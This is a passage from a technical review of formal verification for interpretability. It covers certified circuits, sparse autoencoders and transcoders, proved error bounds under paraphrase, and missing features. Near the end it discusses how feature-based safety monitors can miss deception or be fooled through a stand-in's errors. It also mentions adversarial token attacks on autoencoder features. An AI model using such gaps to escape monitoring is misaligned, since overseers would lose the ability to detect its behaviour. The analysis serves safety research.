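Suppose each of the circuit's class scores is provably within δ of the network's for every input in a region. If the circuit scores class k above class j by more than 2δ on one of these inputs, the network also scores k above j. No margin is needed under what *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) calls top-1 equivalence, where two networks provably assign the same class to every input in the region.

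Hadad and colleagues' main certificates for classifiers don't allow this step, because they bound only the correct class's score. The circuit might score some other class much higher than the network does, so the two could make different predictions. The researchers also tried bounding all ten scores on MNIST, with δ = 4. The certified circuits then contained 28 of the 34 units, and a proof about a circuit's prediction would carry over to the network only if it showed that the circuit's top score beat every other score by more than 8.

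Using the circuit this way also saves little computation. The side-by-side query includes the full network, so a verifier that can handle it can probably prove the property directly on the network. Going through the circuit would be worthwhile only for proving many properties over the same region, with a circuit much smaller than the network.

As with VeriX's explanations, none of this shows that the network's answer is correct.

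### A stability guarantee for larger networks

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a different guarantee, for networks as large as GPT-2 Small and ResNet-101, a deep image classifier. Swapping a few example images can change which circuit a program finds, so their method runs an existing discovery program on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps the parts that it selects consistently. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that these selections would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to a certain number of examples (one in the main image experiments).

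This method scales because it counts selections without analysing what the network computes, so the theorem doesn't show that the circuit matches the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 scored 7% and the certified circuits scored 94%, so the circuits aren't reproducing the network's behaviour. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would have scored 100%. Anani and colleagues proved only that the selection is stable, although they conclude that their circuits "provably reflect the concept".

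### From a matching circuit to an explanation

A certified circuit is a list of parts that does not explain what each part does. Hadad and colleagues tried to interpret the parts of one such circuit, for a CIFAR-10 image of a bird. The certified circuit included a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. On an altered copy of the image, this filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the alteration was, and the other three first-layer filters did not. They suggest that the filter helps to stabilise the output, which is plausible, but they did not test this by removing the filter.

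Several circuits may also match. In the toy network, {v1} and {v2, v4} both match perfectly and share no parts. One reads x2 directly, and the other calculates it from x1 and x1 ⊕ x2. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found that several circuits in small trained networks reproduced the behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. A proof that one circuit matches therefore doesn't show that the network relies on that circuit rather than another.

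## Bounding the error of sparse-feature explanations in language models

A certified circuit consists of a network's own units or filters, but single units in a language model rarely have one clear meaning. Researchers therefore usually explain a language model through a second network that imitates part of it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a verifier to bound how far this second network can deviate from the model when someone rewords the input.

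### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

For each token of a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, 768 in GPT-2, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list twice. First, attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Then an ordinary layered network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token separately.

A sparse autoencoder reads the list h at one layer and tries to reproduce it:

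SAE(h) = D · φ(E · h + b) + c ≈ h

The matrix E and the list b turn h into feature values, 24,576 of them in the GPT-2 autoencoder. The function φ, which is ReLU for GPT-2, sets most of these to zero. D and c then rebuild the 768 numbers from the few features that remain active. A transcoder has the same form but learns to imitate the MLP:

TC(h) = D · φ(E · h + b) + c ≈ MLP(h)

Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

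The language model itself computes with the real MLP and the real h, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, rather than with either of these replacement networks. "The pathogen feature is active" therefore describes the replacement, and is evidence about the model only to the extent that the two match.

A stand-in model built from sparse features can match the original model poorly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes an experiment in which transcoders replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model. The most likely next token stayed the same for only about 50% of prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for one prompt by keeping the original model's attention patterns and adding each layer's error back in. But those corrections are specific to that prompt, so the exact match doesn't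 show how well the stand-in would match the model on a reworded version.

### How much do features change under paraphrase?

Ladner and Althoff open with an example of a request about culturing a sample. The active features for the word "culture" first concern pathogens, so an auditor who reads them blocks the request. After a paraphrase, the features concern workplace culture, and the auditor allows the request.

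The experiment behind the illustration shows less than this. Ladner and Althoff gave Gemma 2 2B the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online". Four of the eight strongest features for "culture" were biological, such as mold growth and molecular biology. They recorded the model's activations for versions of the sentence with one word replaced, for example "somebody" for "someone", and drew a box around those activations. They searched the box for a point that suppressed the four biological features, and found one that pushed all four out of the top eight.

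That point is a list of numbers, and nobody has shown that any sentence produces it. They do not report that writing "somebody" removes the biological features. The new label closest to a workplace is professional accountability, and a feature for "cultural practices" was on the list both before and after.

The larger study has the same limitation. It used sentences from Wikipedia, five models and three levels of rewording. The mildest level replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database, the next replaced every content word before the target word, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence. For each sentence, the researchers searched the box around the resulting activations for the point that most changed the 20 strongest features. They then compared the top-20 lists before and after the change, measuring overlap as the number of features in both lists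 divided by the number in either. The table gives the overlap at each model's worst layer.

| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
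| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

If two lists of 20 share s features, their overlap is s/(40 − s). An overlap of 0.27 therefore means that the lists share eight or nine features, and 0.05 means about two. Ladner and Althoff's conclusion that almost all dominant features change is true of GPT-2's autoencoder, but in Gemma 2 2B's, about ten of the 20 remain even after a full rephrasing.

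A search can miss the point with the lowest overlap, so each figure is an upper bound on the minimum overlap in the box. Real paraphrases may reduce the overlap much less, because most points in a box may not correspond to any text, as with the boxes of CLIP concepts.

### Proving a bound on the gap

Stable features are not enough to make a stand-in trustworthy. An autoencoder that always activated the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap score and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the stand-in's error. For every h in a region, they require that

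|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ or, for a transcoder, |MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ

in each of the 768 numbers separately.

Ideally, the verifier would start with a region at the input and propagate it through the layers. For each word, the region would contain the embeddings of all its synonyms and every blend of them. Current verifiers lose too much precision doing this, so the researchers instead used the boxes of recorded activations, with a new box at each layer.

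An example with one number shows what δ adds to an ordinary test. Suppose h lies between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder has a single feature:

SAE(h) = 1.25 · ReLU(h − 0.2)

At h = 1 it returns exactly 1, so a test there would show no error. At h = 0.6 it returns 0.5, and at h = 0.2 it returns 0. The smallest valid δ is therefore 0.1 on the box from 0.6 to 1, and 0.2 on the whole range.

To prove the bound on the whole range, a verifier must allow for the feature being on or off. It can enclose ReLU(h − 0.2) between two parallel lines, 0.8h − 0.16 and 0.8h. Multiplying by 1.25 puts the autoencoder's output between h − 0.2 and h, so the error is between 0 and 0.2. This bound is exact here, but with thousands of undecided features the slack adds up, as it did in the proofs about the maximum-finding network. At layer 6 of GPT-2, about 74 features are active for a typical original sentence, but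 about 8,400 can be active somewhere in its box.

The real calculation uses the same method on a difference network, which subtracts the stand-in's output from the model's. The autoencoder has only one layer of features, so the verifier can compute each feature's range directly from the box and choose the lines for that feature. It then multiplies E, the slopes of the lines and D into a single 768-by-768 matrix, which avoids tracking a set in 24,576 dimensions. The computation took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff checked the added steps of the soundness argument in the proof assistant Lean.

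The program starts with a guess for δ, usually 100, halving it after each successful proof and doubling it after each failure. It then narrows the range between the largest δ that failed and the smallest δ it proved. An attack also searches the box for a point where the gap is large. The largest gap the attack finds is a lower bound on the true worst case, and the smallest proved δ is an upper bound.

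For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the typical proved δ was below 1. Both the upper and lower bounds rose in later layers, and they were generally higher for transcoders, which have a harder function to imitate. The evidence that the stand-ins are inaccurate comes from the lower bounds, since a high upper bound alone could mean that the verifier was imprecise.

That imprecision is greater for other designs. The Llama autoencoder keeps only its 32 largest features, so whether it keeps one feature depends on all the others. At layer 1, the median worst-case error was between 0.055 and 0.225 after one synonym, and between 0.187 and 1.935 after a full rephrasing. After the full rephrasing, the verifier could not determine whether the autoencoder would keep or drop 131,037 of the 131,072 features. The Gemma autoencoders switch features on with a sudden jump, which is also hard to bound tightly.

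### Retraining the autoencoder for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff next retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder. During training, they computed a set containing every error the autoencoder could make inside a box, and penalised both the size of that set and the error at the original input. On sentences held back from training, the median proved δ fell by about 90%.

They also report that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹. This is the same result in another form, since a box ten times narrower in each of 768 dimensions has 10⁷⁶⁸ times less volume.

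The retrained autoencoder's median bound was still about 50, which is very weak. The boxes typically extended only 0.69 from their centres, so a stand-in that always returned the centre of the box would have been off by at most 0.69, though no single constant would work for every sentence.

A second experiment used boxes of equal width in every dimension. The table gives the median proved δ.

| Largest change to each number | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
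|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining improved the bound for the larger boxes but made it almost three times worse for the smallest. The retrained autoencoder was probably less accurate on ordinary sentences, where Ladner and Althoff acknowledge a slight loss.

It also activated fewer features, about 14 per input instead of 74. They count this as a gain in interpretability because a person has less to read, but it could also mean that the autoencoder no longer represents some of what it did before. They don't report checking whether the old labels still fit the retrained features.

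### Separating the stand-in's error from the model's fragility

The verifier can also prove that a feature stays among the strongest 20. It computes the feature's lowest possible value in the box and counts how many other features could reach that value. If fewer than 20 could, the feature is certain to stay in the top 20. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test.

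Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model. If a synonym substantially changes the model's activations, an accurate stand-in should show different features. They point out that GPT-2's predicted next token changes for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

That figure shows some fragility, but not that the model caused the features' instability. A next token can change because two candidates were almost tied, and such a change may involve few features. The retrained autoencoder's proved error is also too large to rule out the autoencoder as the cause. Two or three features provably survive everywhere in the box, including at points that no sentence reaches, so more may survive real paraphrases.

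In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used real text to test separately how much an attack changes the autoencoder's features and how much it changes the model's own activations. They replaced or appended one token, chosen to disrupt the features as much as possible. Only about 20–30% of the originally active features then remained among the strongest. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's activations to detect concepts such as whether a prompt was harmful or a news title was about business. The attacks made the probes miss the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often, so the model had kept the broad concept even though the autoencoder's strongest features changed.

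Replacing one word with an ordinary synonym changed about 30% of the active features on average, but never switched off any of the strong features that Li and colleagues had selected for testing. Deliberate attacks switched off about 90% of such features. An auditor who reads the strongest few features is therefore less likely to be misled by ordinary rewording than by a deliberate attack.

These results suggest that the stand-in is the weaker part for broad concepts. They don't settle this for finer details, since a probe for "harmful" can succeed even when the model no longer represents which harm the prompt describes. To help show which of the two is weaker, one could run the actual paraphrases behind Ladner and Althoff's boxes and compare the model's activations, the autoencoder's error and the features for each.

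### Chaining the layers together

Each proof covers one stand-in, at one layer and one token position, for activations inside one box. To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose chaining such proofs. The verifier would start with the region of synonyms at the input and prove that the first layer maps it into the second layer's box. It would do the same at every later layer, and separately bound the stand-in's error in each box. If every step succeeded, the bounds would hold for all the paraphrases.

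The chain currently breaks because the boxes are too small to contain the proven range of the previous layer's outputs. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes would have to be about five times wider. The equal-width experiment suggests that this would make the bounds much looser. Increasing the change from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median bound from 320 to 51,200 for the original autoencoder, and from 95 to 18,102 for the retrained one.

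More computation might tighten the bounds on the layers' outputs enough to fit smaller boxes. A developer could also retrain the language model to react less to synonyms, but the proof would then be about the retrained model. Even a complete chain would only bound the errors of stand-ins running alongside the original model's computation, so it would not show that a model built entirely from stand-ins behaves like the original.

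### Features that the stand-in lacks

To conclude that a model is not representing anything dangerous, a safety auditor needs a stand-in that has both a small error and a feature for every danger the auditor cares about. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a faithful stand-in can still be incomplete.

The bound δ limits the error in each number of the residual stream separately. Suppose the model represents a concept by adding a pattern spread evenly over all 768 numbers. An autoencoder that leaves the pattern out can still meet a bound of δ = 1 if the pattern changes no number by more than 1. Such a pattern can have a length of √768, or about 28.

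An autoencoder can reproduce the residual stream exactly without having meaningful features. Any number h equals ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), so two features for each number in the residual stream, 1,536 in total, are enough. Each feature would be as hard to interpret as the number it copies, and about half would be active at once. An autoencoder is useful as an explanation only if its features are also sparse and correctly labelled, and δ doesn't measure either property.

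Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial activations from a known list in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four leading types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This is worrying for safety, because a dangerous concept may well be rare in the text used to train the autoencoder.

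A feature can also exist but fail to fire when its concept is present. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that stays off for the word "short" because a more specific feature fires instead. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring how many of a concept's real cases its feature catches. This is possible for starting letters, but for a concept like deception someone would first have to collect reliable examples from inside a model.

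Ladner and Althoff suggest that an error that stays large after training may indicate too few features. This is a useful warning sign, but a loose verifier would also produce a large error, and a small error wouldn't show that every important feature was present.

### Readable features from random networks

The usual tests of autoencoder features do not measure completeness. In one common test, a language model receives a feature's label and has to pick out the tokens that activate the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on autoencoders for transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies of them with random weights, and the scores were similar in many settings. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a high score shows that the label fits the feature,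 but not that the feature is part of a computation the model learned.

Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Autoencoders can therefore pick up learned structure even though the standard score doesn't detect it.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem when they restricted the autoencoder instead of the model. They forced each feature's direction to stay close to its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on a test of editing the model through its features (0.73 compared with 0.72). They reproduced 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for normal ones. If nearly random directions can do this well, a small reconstruction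 error is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, even with a proven bound on that error.

The features also depend on chance. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can behave alike without learning reproducible features. An auditor could therefore draw different conclusions from two equally accurate autoencoders.

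### Using features without a proof

Features can still be useful when someone tests the result on the model itself. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method for removing a model's knowledge of a topic such as biological toxins. It uses an autoencoder to find features related to the topic, then edits the model's weights to remove them. Accuracy on the topic fell to near chance, while general abilities remained. If the features had been wrong, tests of the edited model could have exposed the failure. PISCES uses the autoencoder only to choose where to edit, much as a verifier can use an unproved attribution to choose the order of its tests.

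Using features to monitor a model is riskier because a missing or suppressed feature raises no alarm. Barez and colleagues warn against treating "we found no deception mechanism in the stand-in" as evidence that the model has none, and recommend stating how much of the model the analysis covered. Provably tight bounds would make such a monitor harder to fool through the stand-in's errors, but they wouldn't add features that the stand-in lacks.

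Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in practice. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey for general readers, reports that attempts to use feature maps for tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still call autoencoders a valuable tool and describe a new variant. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for judging interpretability by its results on testable safety-related tasks. That standard suits a tool for suggesting edits or experiments, but it is harder to apply to rare failures because a test may contain no examples of them.

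Researchers might also be able to do without a stand-in. *I Can See Everything*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and some interpretability researchers were much less impressed than the post's most enthusiastic readers. If the estimate holds up, researchers could read more of the model directly, and reconstruction error would matter less. They would still have to show that a neuron's label covers every case in which the neuron affects the output, including its minor jobs.
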